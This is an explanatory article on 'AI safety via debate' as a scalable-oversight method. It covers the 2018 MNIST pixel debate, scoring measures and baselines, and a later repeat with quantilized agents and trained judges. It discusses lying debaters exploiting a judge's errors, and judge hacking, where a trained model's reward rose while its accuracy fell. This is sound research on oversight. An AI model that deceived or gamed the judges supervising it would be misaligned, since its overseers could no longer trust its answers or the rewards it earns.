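# Debate experiments from MNIST pixels to language models

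## How a debate experiment works and how it is scored

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue over a question before a judge, and each earns its reward by winning the judge's verdict. The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI. They tried it on a toy game in which two programs reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier. Since then, researchers have staged debates between people about short stories, and between language models about science, code and mathematics. The results seem contradictory, but much of the contradiction comes from differences in what the experiments measure and which baselines they use.

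### The problem and the game

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a language model towards outputs that people score or rank highly. This works only as far as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives examples where unaided people probably cannot: machine code is too technical, a corporate network is too complex, and the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem arrive too late. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true from false, RLHF will train a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Researchers call the search for a way around this problem "scalable oversight".

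One remedy is a second AI system that points out flaws in the answer. But a person may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, so the criticism needs a critic of its own, and that critic needs another. Irving and colleagues reached debate by following this regress to its end. Their game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
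3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and one debater's gain is the other's loss.

The judge also needs instructions, and the paper suggests wording such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

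Debaters are rewarded only according to the verdict, so their incentive to be honest depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Where that holds, an opponent can expose a lie more easily than the liar can defend it, so lying stops being a good strategy. Irving and colleagues hoped that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing alone) both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They also hoped that ordinary training methods would find something close to such an equilibrium, and that debaters trained this way would be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures.

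The central claim behind debate is empirical and may hold in some settings and fail in others, depending largely on the judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) guessed that debate would correct the biases of a judge above some level of ability, but that debaters would learn to exploit a weaker judge's biases. They did not know whether people are above that level.

### Why one line of argument can be enough

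The 2018 paper explains the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. It does not stop just because the judge feels certain, since the judge might have felt sure of Bali after the opening answers, having forgotten about the passport.

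The debaters leave out a great deal, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. The complete case for either destination is a tree too large for any person to read, in which every answer branches into all the possible objections and every objection into all the possible replies. A single debate follows one path through the tree, and the path is informative because skilled opponents chose it. If Alice had a better objection than the passport, she would have used it, so when the passport objection fails, the judge can infer that her other objections would have failed too. But if Alice is bad at predicting which objections will succeed, the judge can infer little about the rest from this failure.

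Debate also depends on precommitment, the rule that a debater must name its answer before making any move. This rule would seem odd in ordinary conversation. Suppose Alice answers Alaska, Bob answers Bali, and Alice then says "Wait, no...Hawaii!" She should lose, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. Without precommitment, a liar could keep changing its story to fit whatever the opponent had just shown, and one path would no longer represent the whole tree of possible debates.

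Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, offers a formal analogy for debate. In it, the judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. On its own, H can settle the problems in the class P. If one agent proposes a solution x and H only has to check it, H can settle problems in NP, which have the form "is there an x such that H(q, x) accepts?" If an opponent then replies with y, the question becomes "is there an x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every y?" Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". With polynomially many rounds and optimal play, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, suppose the question is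 how many primes lie below some huge number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and so on, until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and test that one number for primality, although the range holds exponentially many numbers. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only", and the caution is deserved because the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who applies a fixed procedure without error.

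### What experimenters change

Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can look up, but experimenters couldn't check the judge's decisions on such questions. They therefore use questions with known answers and hide the answers from the judge. In 2018, AI systems were also weaker than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters more information than the judge instead of relying on them to reason better. The debaters see a picture or text that the judge does not, and they may reveal only small pieces of it. The pieces must be genuine because the judge needs some real evidence to decide between the debaters. If two debaters watched a coin land and the judge could never see it, for example, the judge would have no way to tell who was right about the result.

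Hiding evidence from the judge makes experiments possible, but it is an imperfect substitute for a gap in ability. Debaters can help a judge who has not read a story by pointing to the right page, but it is harder to help one who cannot follow a proof. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) made this objection and argued that the gap between judge and debaters should also come from differences in reasoning and skill. Some later experiments accordingly use a weaker model as the judge and show it everything.

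The other common change is to require one debater to lie. In the original game, both debaters may defend the same answer. Most experiments instead assign the correct answer to one debater, the honest debater, and a wrong answer to the other. One reason is that people are often inclined to tell the truth, and a debate between two honest people doesn't show whether lies succeed. Another is that if the honest debater can beat any liar, then honesty is the optimal strategy, and a system trained to play optimally should end up honest. Testing this requires skilled liars. Irving and Askell warned that in an experiment with debaters picked at random, honesty might win only because the liars lacked practice. Language models raise a similar concern because developers have usually trained them to be honest, which may handicap a model told to argue for a falsehood.

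### Scores and baselines

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's final answer is correct. Honest win rate is the share of debates that the honest debater wins. When two debaters defend different answers and the judge must pick one of them, the two measures are equal for any given set of debates. Reporting them separately becomes useful when the debaters differ in strength. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) calculated judge accuracy from debates between two copies of the same model, so that neither side was more skilled. They then used matches between different models to test whether a model wins more often when it defends the correct answer.

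In other experiments, a proposer gives an answer, a critic examines or attacks it, and a judge decides whether it is right. Proposer accuracy is the share of questions the proposer answers correctly, whatever the judge decides. Judge accuracy can be very misleading in this format. If the proposer is right nine times in ten and the judge approves every answer, the judge scores 90% without catching any errors. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) use a scheme of this kind, which they call OpenTrust, to argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for alignment. They prefer to compare the probability the judge gives to an agent's answer when the agent argues for the truth with the probability when the same agent argues for a falsehood. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the "agent score difference" is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29.

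*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) addresses the same problem by reporting macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge recognises correct answers and how well it recognises wrong ones. A judge that approves every answer would score about 47%.

A score is hard to interpret without a comparison. The simplest is the no-help baseline, the judge's accuracy when answering alone. The usual alternative is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single agent argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may ask questions. The experimenters assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time. They meant this as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the expert is unreliable and the person cannot check the expert's claims. One of the experimenters later defended the even split in a comment under Fabien Roger's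 *Open consultancy* (2024). If the consultant were right 90% of the time, a judge could reach 90% accuracy by deferring to it, and the comparison would be little help in measuring the value of the supervision.

A gain over the no-help baseline shows that the judge does better with the debate than without it. A gain over consultancy shows that a judge who is going to hear arguments anyway does better when someone argues back. Debate can produce the second gain without the first. For example, a judge might get 70% of questions right alone, 60% with a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time, and 70% with a debate. Debate then beats consultancy by ten percentage points, but the judge is no more accurate than when answering alone. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 on tasks where the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy, but its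 advantage over the judge answering alone was small or absent. They conceded that consultancy is probably a weak baseline.

When the evidence is hidden from the judge, the no-help baseline becomes too easy to beat. A judge who has not read the story can do little more than guess, so almost any honest quotation would help. Consultancy is then the more informative comparison, because the consultant also supplies quotations. Michael and colleagues doubled the amount of text the consultant could write per round to match the two debaters' combined limit.

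Roger proposed "open consultancy", in which the consultant chooses its side. He considered this a stronger baseline than assigning the consultant a side, and thought anyone testing a debate format should try to beat it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) argues for measuring what the judge believed before the debate, since a judge who already knew the answer will make debate look successful. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, which used questions about science fiction stories, the judges began between 45% and 55% confident in 91% of debates, so they had little prior knowledge that could distort the results.

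Gap recovered puts a gain on a scale. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, devised the measure for strong models that learn from weaker ones, and debate researchers have borrowed it:

gap recovered = (result − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The ceiling might be the accuracy of a judge who can read the hidden text, or of a model trained on the true answers. In an invented case with a baseline of 50%, a ceiling of 90% and a debate result of 70%, debate gains 20 of a possible 40 points, so it recovers half the gap. This fraction doesn't show how large the gap is. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a baseline of 72.63%, a debate result of 74.74% and a ceiling of 77.30%. There, a gain of about two points recovers 45% of the gap, nearly the same fraction as in the invented case.

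### Helping a judge and training a model

Those last figures are proposer accuracies measured after training, and they come from a different kind of experiment than most of those above. In the more common kind, researchers have existing models argue, without further training, and see whether the judge does better. Debate here is meant to help someone decide whether to accept an answer. Chatbot users already face that decision, but they normally have only one model defending its answer, an arrangement that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens to consultancy.

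The 2018 proposal was for a training method in which the judge's verdict is the reward and the debaters are trained to win more often. After training, users need only the answer from step 2 of the game, not the debate. The main question is then whether those answers have improved, which proposer accuracy measures. Judge accuracy still matters because bad verdicts make bad rewards, but approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. Elasky and colleagues observe that the first error teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward.

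Results with untrained debaters and results with trained debaters are only indirect evidence about each other. In theory, debate gives accurate supervision once training has converged, so a failure to help the judge with untrained debaters does not refute the theory. Success with untrained debaters doesn't guarantee success after training either. Training reinforces whatever wins, including judge hacking, which is winning the judge's approval through the judge's errors rather than through a better answer or argument. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model in 2026 against a judge with no critic present, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. They could see this only because they had the true answers and had kept them out of the debate training.

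Keeping the true answers out of training also limits what an experimenter may do with the judge. A fixed judge is a machine judge whose weights stay the same while debaters search or train against it, so it cannot adapt to what they discover. A trained judge learns from the debates using the true answers, which nobody would have in real use. Irving and colleagues thought that training the judge and debaters together would therefore be a particularly bad test of debate, and they froze the classifier before their pixel game began.

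## The 2018 pixel debate on MNIST

The only experiment with results in the 2018 paper uses MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Language models could not yet sustain an argument, so Irving and colleagues built a debate game that uses pixels instead of sentences. The debaters see the whole digit and pick a handful of its pixels, which are all the judge sees. "Each pixel is the argument," Irving said in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019).

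### A judge that sees six pixels

The judge is a small convolutional neural network, an image classifier that learns to recognise local patterns such as edges and curves. Irving and colleagues took its design from a TensorFlow tutorial and changed only the input. The network receives two grids of numbers instead of a full image. One grid has a 1 for each revealed pixel, the other has each revealed pixel's brightness, and both have zeros everywhere else. MNIST digits are white on black, and the experimenters revealed only nonzero pixels, which belong to the pen stroke.

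The judge was trained by supervised learning on the correct labels. For each training image, a program picked six nonzero pixels at random, and the network learned to guess the digit from them. After 30,000 batches of 128 images, it was right 59.4% of the time. A separate judge for a four-pixel version trained for 50,000 batches and reached 48.2%. Blind guessing would give about 10%, so even a few random pixels carry a good deal of information. Irving said in the interview that the network had trained to convergence. More training would therefore not have helped it much, and its weakness comes from how little of the image it sees.

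From this point on, the judge's weights stayed fixed.

### Debaters that search instead of learning

At the start of a game, the debater assigned to be honest names the true digit and the other names a wrong one. They then take turns revealing one nonzero pixel each to the judge, up to a total of six or four. The judge network gives every digit a score, called a logit, and the debater whose digit has the higher score wins, regardless of the scores of the other eight digits.

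The blog post by Irving and colleagues announcing the work includes an example in which the image shows a 5 and the liar has claimed it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, where a 5 and a 6 look alike. The honest debater replies with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink, and the judge chooses the 5.

No one trained these debaters. They choose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to look ahead by trying out many possible continuations. Before each move, the search makes 10,000 rollouts. Each rollout follows one sequence of pixels to the end of the game and asks the judge who would win. The program then plays the move that it has tried most often. To decide which continuation to try next, it uses a rule from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which gives a bonus to neglected moves:

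bonus = P × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

AlphaGo Zero gets P from a neural network that estimates how promising each move is. The pixel game has no such network, so P is one divided by the number of nonzero pixels. With 100 nonzero pixels and 10,000 visits to the position, an untried move gets a bonus of 1, and a move tried 99 times gets 0.01.

The search runs directly on the test images and can query the judge throughout. Irving and colleagues describe this as a model of the limiting case in which debaters make no generalisation errors, so they never play worse because an image differs from those they trained on. Play is still imperfect, because an image with 100 nonzero pixels allows more than 850 billion sequences of six pixels, and 10,000 rollouts cover very few of them.

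The liar also has to choose which wrong digit to claim. Irving and colleagues tried all nine for each image and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies won. This favours the liar, who in effect knows in advance which lie will work best. It also means that random errors in the search hurt the honest debater more. If the honest debater should win all nine games but has a 1% chance of losing each one through a random error, it will win all nine only about 91% of the time. To reduce this effect, they played three games with different random seeds for each lie and averaged the results before taking the liar's best. Without the averaging, the honest debater's overall win rate would have been 87.7% instead of 88.9% with six pixels, and 83.8% instead of 85.2% with four.

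### The results

The paper also reports a version of the game without precommitment, in which the liar never names a digit. The judge picks the digit with the highest of the ten scores, and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit. The table gives results for both versions, split by who moves first.

| Pixels | First to move | Judge accuracy on random pixels | Honest win rate without precommitment | Honest win rate with precommitment |
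|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest debater | | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | liar | | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | mean | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | honest debater | | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | liar | | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | mean | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest debater's win rate is higher than the judge's accuracy on random pixels in every row, but the margin is sometimes small. With four pixels, no precommitment and the honest debater moving first, it is under three percentage points.

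According to the blog post, an image probably contains more pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie. If so, three well-chosen honest pixels can outweigh three well-chosen dishonest ones. This would explain why debate helps more than random pixels, even though a hostile player picks half the pixels shown to the judge. The results fit this explanation, although the experiment did not test it separately.

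Precommitment makes a larger difference than the extra pixels. The honest debater does better in a four-pixel debate with precommitment (85.2%) than in a six-pixel debate without it (74.4%). A liar who hasn't named a digit can start with pixels that fit several wrong answers, then choose one that the honest debater has failed to rule out. If the liar has already named an 8, the honest debater only has to make the image look less like an 8 than like the true digit.

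### Comparing like with like

Some of the jump in accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% could come from the judge having fewer options. With random pixels, the judge chooses among ten digits, but in a debate with precommitment it chooses between two, so guessing would be right half the time.

The nine games per image answer part of this objection. Write z(k, m) for the judge's score for digit k when it sees the set of pixels m, known as a mask, and let t be the true digit. A ten-way guess is correct when

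z(t, m) > z(k, m) for every wrong digit k.

A guess among the ten digits from the mask m is correct exactly when nine inequalities hold, and an honest debater who had to beat all nine lies on that same mask would need the same nine. The 59.4% figure is therefore also how often the truth would beat all nine lies if six random pixels replaced the debate.

With precommitment, however, the nine lies do not share a mask. Each lie has its own game, which ends with its own mask m<sub>k</sub>, and the honest debater needs only

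z(t, m<sub>k</sub>) > z(k, m<sub>k</sub>) for every wrong digit k.

The honest debater can therefore choose different pixels against each lie. If the image is a 5 and the liar claims a 6, the honest debater can show the top right corner. Against a 3, it can show the short vertical stroke at the upper left, which a 3 lacks. Without precommitment, there is only one game and one final mask, so the same three pixels have to rule out both lies.

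The game without precommitment is therefore the closest comparison to the random-pixel figures. In that game, accuracy rises by 15.0 points with six pixels (59.4% to 74.4%) and 11.5 points with four (48.2% to 59.7%). Naming the lie in advance accounts for the remaining 14.5 points with six pixels and 25.5 points with four. With four pixels, that is more than two thirds of the total gain.

The larger figures are still meaningful because they measure how often a judge can settle a dispute between the truth and one named falsehood, which is the judge's task in the full proposal. But they need a different baseline. If the liar had to name a digit before the judge saw six random pixels, the judge would probably do better than 59.4%, because its errors on random pixels are spread over many wrong digits and the liar could name only one. The paper reports random-pixel results only for the ten-way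 guess, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the debaters' choice of pixels and how much from precommitment alone.

### The advantage of moving second

The honest debater does better in every version when the liar moves first. Without precommitment the difference is 17.4 points with four pixels and 14.1 with six. With precommitment it is about three points in both cases.

Irving and colleagues use a strategy-stealing argument to explain why moving second is an advantage. If a debater can win when moving first, it can also win when moving second by ignoring the opponent's latest pixel on each turn and taking it into account one turn later. It then makes the same moves it would have made as first player, and the result is the same because the judge sees only the final mask, not the order of the reveals. Moving second is therefore never worse, and it can be better because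 the opponent can't reply to the last pixel.

The limits of the search probably add to this advantage. When one pixel remains to be revealed, 10,000 rollouts are enough to try every candidate. The player who opens a six-pixel game has to spread the same number over sequences five moves longer. The experiment used only one search budget, so its results cannot separate the effect of limited search from the advantage that would exist under perfect play.

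The order effect matters for more than fairness. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a mathematical model inspired by the pixel game, which they call feature debate. A world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question asks for some quantity that depends on the features, and the debaters take turns revealing true values. In the model, one debater wants to push the judge's final estimate up and the other wants to push it down. If x is the choice of the debater who pushes up, y the choice of the other, and φ the resulting estimate, then

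max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>y</sub> φ(x, y) ≤ min<sub>y</sub> max<sub>x</sub> φ(x, y).

On the left, the debater who pushes the estimate up moves first. On the right, it moves second and can react, so the estimate is never lower than on the left. Kovařík and Carey prove that the difference between the two sides limits how accurate the debate can be. If changing the order moves the judge's final estimate by some amount, the worst error that optimal debaters can produce is at least half that amount. They draw the practical rule that a debate is probably a poor guide to the truth when the order of play makes a significant difference to the rewards.

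The rule applies only loosely to MNIST, because a trained classifier is not the model's idealised judge. The pattern still matches, since the order effect is large in the version where lies often succeed and small in the version where they rarely do. But a small order effect doesn't guarantee accuracy. When every feature is an independent piece of evidence, order makes no difference in the model, yet the judge can still be wrong because one side had more evidence left to show when the debate ended.

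Irving and colleagues suggest several ways to remove an order effect. The debaters could move simultaneously, or the judge could compare two debates with opposite move orders. They also mention komi, the extra points that compensate the second player in Go. In debate, the compensation would have to go to whichever side the order disadvantages.

### Why 8 and 9 make good lies

With six pixels and precommitment, the liar wins 11.1% of the time. The judge's errors on random pixels show no obvious pattern, but in debate the successful lies cluster on 8 and 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 is especially easy.

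The likely cause is the rule that debaters may reveal only nonzero pixels. Almost every inked pixel of a 5 could also belong to an 8, which has additional strokes on the left and right that close its two loops. A 5 has gaps where those strokes would be, but the honest debater is not allowed to reveal them. Irving and colleagues also note that if debaters could reveal black background pixels, an honest one could prove that a digit is not an 8 by pointing to a black spot where an 8 would be white. Similarly, closing the top of a 4 makes it look like a 9.

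This repair would need a new judge as well as a new rule, because the existing judge's training data included no revealed black pixels. The two input grids can represent such a pixel, with a 1 in one grid and a 0 in the other.

Kovařík and Carey use the term "unfair questions" for questions on which one side needs a longer argument than the other. Their example is a claim that a series of features all have the value 1. An honest debater who defends the claim has to reveal them all, while a liar who denies it only has to avoid revealing any. In the pixel game, the experimenters introduced the unfairness themselves when they decided which evidence to admit. The total error rate may not show such a problem. A judge that fails whenever someone claims an 8 is different from one that fails on one digit in nine at random, because a debater trained against the first judge could learn to claim 8s.

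### The argument for a fixed judge

The judge learned from random pixels but then had to assess pixels that two opponents had chosen. Irving and colleagues ruled out improving it by training it on the debates too, because joint training "assumes knowledge of the truth at game time". With joint training, a good score might come from the MNIST labels and have little to do with the debate.

The fixed judge needed labels for its first round of training, but it learned from them only how to read digits from random pixels, not which tricks liars use. This makes it a reasonable stand-in for a person who brings general knowledge to a debate and isn't told the correct answer.

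The network is a poor stand-in for a human judge in another respect, because it does not account for how the evidence was selected. If the liar claims a 6 and shows only the lower curve, a person who knows the debaters chose their evidence might wonder why there is nothing from the long stroke on the left, where a real 6 would have plenty of ink. The network treats every mask as a random sample, in which a missing stroke is only weak evidence that the stroke does not exist. Kovařík and Carey make the same simplification in their model, where the judge updates its beliefs correctly on each feature but ignores the fact that a debater selected it. The 88.9% accuracy could therefore understate how well judges who understand the game would do.

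The result could also be too optimistic, because the honest debater exploits the judge's quirks as freely as the liar does. It searches for any pixels that raise the true digit's score relative to the false digit's, whether or not a person would find them convincing, so some of its wins may come from those quirks rather than from good evidence.

### What the game leaves out

The debaters could consult the judge far more often than anyone could consult a person. A six-pixel debate with precommitment took 1.62 million consultations per image for each order of play (nine lies, three seeds, six moves and 10,000 rollouts per move). With a human judge, a debater might practise on a model trained to predict human verdicts, as the 2018 paper proposes in order to save human time, but it would then be searching for pixels or sentences that convince the model, and these might not convince a person.

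The result is also limited because the experiment assigned one debater to be honest. On some images the lying debater wins, and a debater that could choose its digit and was rewarded only for winning would have an incentive to lie about them. The experiment measured how common such images are. It did not train any agent to test whether it would become honest, and the search programs never had to identify the digit.

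A dishonest debater can choose misleading pixels but cannot claim that a black pixel is white. Debates in natural language, however, consist mostly of claims that could be false. Irving and colleagues approached this difficulty in a companion game for people, in which the debaters could say anything about a picture of a cat or a dog and each reveal one true pixel.

The most serious gap is the lack of a consultancy arm, in which one player would name a digit, right or wrong, and choose all six pixels unopposed. Random pixels are a weak baseline because nobody selects them. A debate gives the judge both selected pixels and an opponent who selects against them, and the comparison with random pixels doesn't show which of the two made the difference. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) describes a related one-sided design. A judge called Arthur receives part of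 an image from either a helpful selector, Merlin, or a hostile one, Morgana, without knowing which of them sent it. Arthur may also answer "Don't know!", which counts as a success against Morgana. The MNIST judge doesn't have that option and must name a winner even when the two scores are almost level. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* supplies the missing comparison by repeating the pixel experiment with a consultant and with judges trained on the debates.

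## The pixel debate repeated with a consultant and trained judges

In the repeat of the pixel experiment, a fixed judge's accuracy on MNIST rose from about 61% with random evidence to 90% when a consultant chose all the evidence unopposed, and to between 89% and 90% with debate. The large gain therefore didn't require an opponent. Whether an opponent added anything depended on how hard the agents searched for evidence that impressed the judge, and on whether the judge had learned how they chose it.

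### The new game

The experimenters shrank each image and divided it into 36 small blocks of pixels, called cells. The judge now sees four cells, so each image has 58,905 possible masks, or choices of which four to show. The judge is again a small convolutional network trained to classify images from random masks. A second network, trained on whole images, provides a ceiling for the judge's accuracy.

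The images come from MNIST, FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Each dataset appears in its original form and in a "whitened" form, where the images are transformed so that all ten classes have the same average image and the same correlations between pixels. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixels can then do no better than chance, so telling the classes apart requires more complicated patterns.

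A proposer names a class and reveals cells to support it. In consultancy, the proposer picks all four cells. In debate, the proposer picks two and a critic picks two. The critic either goes after the proposer has shown both of its cells (a two-turn debate) or alternates with the proposer one cell at a time (a four-turn debate). The experimenters no longer assign anyone a true or false answer to defend. The proposer names whichever class will end up with the highest score, so the consultant chooses its own side, as in *Open consultancy*.

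The main measure is proposer accuracy, which the experimenters call selection accuracy. It is how often the proposer or consultant names the true class. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's own top-scoring class is the true one, whether or not either agent named it.

### A fixed judge against agents at full strength

When the judge is fixed, the agents play by exact minimax. They work through every possible sequence of moves and assume the opponent always makes the reply that hurts them most. Imperfect search therefore cannot affect these results, although it could in 2018. The critic does not name a class in these games and only tries to lower the judge's score for the proposer's class.

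The table gives selection accuracy for consultancy and for four-turn debate. Accuracy in two-turn debates was within about 0.3 points of that in four-turn ones. The other columns give the judge's accuracy at classifying an image from one random mask, its accuracy when its scores are averaged over all 58,905 masks, and the second network's accuracy on the whole image.

| Images | One random mask | Average over all masks | Consultancy | Debate | Whole image |
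|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

Debate beats consultancy on all six sets of images, by 4.8 to 22.9 points. On the whitened clothing images, consultancy does worse than showing the judge cells picked at random.

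The consultant fails because it looks for the single mask that makes the judge most confident in any class. With 58,905 masks to choose from, it often finds an unusual combination of cells that makes the judge confidently wrong. Suppose an image of a 5 has only three possible masks. Across them, the judge assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.05 to a 5, and 0.10, 0.20 and 0.95 to an 8. The consultant claims an 8 because 0.95 is the highest probability, even though a 5 has the higher average, 0.58 to 0.42.

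A critic makes this trick much harder because a misleading mask needs four particular cells and the proposer controls only two. The proposer's best strategy is to name a class that holds up against many different replies from the critic, which in these images is usually the true class.

Four cells are enough to convince the judge of the right answer, so a shortage of evidence does not explain its remaining errors. In a separate test, an agent picked the mask that best supported the whole-image network's answer, and the judge came within about 0.7 points of that network's accuracy on five of the six sets and within 2.3 points on the sixth. Evidently, four cells can also convince the judge of many wrong answers.

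### Quantilizers as a dial on search

The averages in the table are a problem for debate, because an agent that selects no evidence and names the class the judge favours on average over every mask does about as well as a debater with perfect foresight. The experimenters tested agents between these two extremes using quantilizers, which the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor introduced as a safer alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action.

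A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. If q is 0.01, a harmful trick that had a one in a million chance now has at most a one in ten thousand chance. The expected harm from the agent's behaviour is also at most 1/q times what it would be under the trusted distribution, however one measures harm.

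In the image game, the trusted distribution is a uniformly random choice of cells. The consultant ranks all the masks by how confident they make the judge and keeps the top k. It then names the class with the highest average score over those k masks and shows one of them at random. With k = 1, the consultant is at full strength. With k = 58,905, it names the class with the highest average score over all masks. Debaters work similarly, except that they choose each move at random from the k best available. The class is never random, because mixing in random labels would lower a weak agent's accuracy towards 10%.

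As k shrank and the consultant became more capable, its selection accuracy fell on every set of images, by 3.1 points on ordinary MNIST and by 22.8 on whitened MNIST. Debate's accuracy stayed roughly level, ending between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above the average over all masks. Even at its best setting with two equally capable debaters, debate exceeded that average by only 2.9 points on whitened FashionMNIST, 1.9 on MNIST and less than one point on the other sets.

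The quantilized agents are an odd model of a weak or humanlike player. Their moves are partly random, but they calculate exactly how random all later moves will be, whereas a person who plays badly usually also predicts later moves badly.

As the consultant became more capable, judge accuracy on five of the six datasets first rose because the consultant found clearer evidence, then fell as it began to exploit the judge's errors. Accuracy peaked when the consultant was between 78% and 95% of the way to full strength. On MNIST, accuracy did not decline. With each protocol at its best setting, judges were more accurate with consultancy than with debate on four of the six datasets, and debate led by at most 1.2 points on the other two.

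A stronger critic generally made the proposer's answer slightly more likely to be true, but it made the judge less accurate, because the critic had chosen half of the visible cells to weaken the proposer's case. So a format that is good for training an honest proposer may be poor at helping someone read the evidence. Two cells are also a large share to give the critic when there are only four, and the experimenters suggest trying a split of three and one.

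### Judges that learn how the agents choose

The fixed judge treats its four cells as a random sample, which they are not. In the second half of the study, the experimenters trained judges on the game itself. At each training step, the agents find their best play against the current judge, the judge scores the result, and a small update moves the judge's output towards the true label. The agents have no weights to train and search again after each update.

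Searching every possible sequence would take too long, so the experiment limited each protocol to 1,296 candidate plays per image. The consultant considered 1,296 random masks. In two-turn debates, the proposer considered 36 pairs of cells and the critic considered 36 replies to each. In four-turn debates, the debaters chose among six cells at each move (6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296).

The experimenters also varied whether and when the critic had to name a class. Under the asymmetric rule, the critic names no class, as in the fixed-judge games, which makes criticism easier because the critic never has to defend an alternative. Under the symmetric rule, the critic names a class straight after the proposer, and the payoff is the judge's score for the proposer's class minus its score for the critic's. Under the "last" rule, the critic names its class only after all four cells are visible.

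The MNIST results follow. "Cells only" means the judge saw only the evidence, as in 2018, and "cells and claims" means it also saw the classes the agents had named.

| Format | Judge accuracy, cells only | Selection accuracy, cells only | Judge accuracy, cells and claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | | 94.4% |
| Asymmetric debate, two turns | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Asymmetric debate, four turns | 85.2% | 86.8% | 88.9% |
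| Symmetric debate, two turns | 58.4% | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| Symmetric debate, four turns | 58.6% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| "Last" debate, two turns | 87.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% |
| "Last" debate, four turns | 81.4% | 84.6% | 88.8% |

No version of debate clearly beat consultancy in these experiments. On MNIST, accuracy had little room to improve above 94%, but there was plenty of room on the whitened clothing images, where the ceiling was 97%. The consultant reached 75.5% on those images and the best debate reached 76.2%. That lead is too small to mean much, since the same consultancy format scored 76.6% in another run with a slightly different network and longer training. On CIFAR-10, debate led by about one point in a run with a smaller search, but the experimenters judged the difference not statistically significant.

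Training the judge removed most of the weakness that had made consultancy do so badly. On the whitened clothing images, consultancy's accuracy rose from 50.6% with the fixed judge to 75.5% with a trained one. The comparison is not exact, because the consultant facing the trained judge searched only about 2% of the masks and so had less chance to find a misleading one. But extra search no longer seemed to do harm. In the later run on the same images, accuracy was 73.6% when the consultant considered 324 masks and 76.6% when it considered 1,296. The judge's confidence was also about right. It gave the answers of the consultant that considered 1,296 masks an average probability of 77.8%, close to their actual accuracy.

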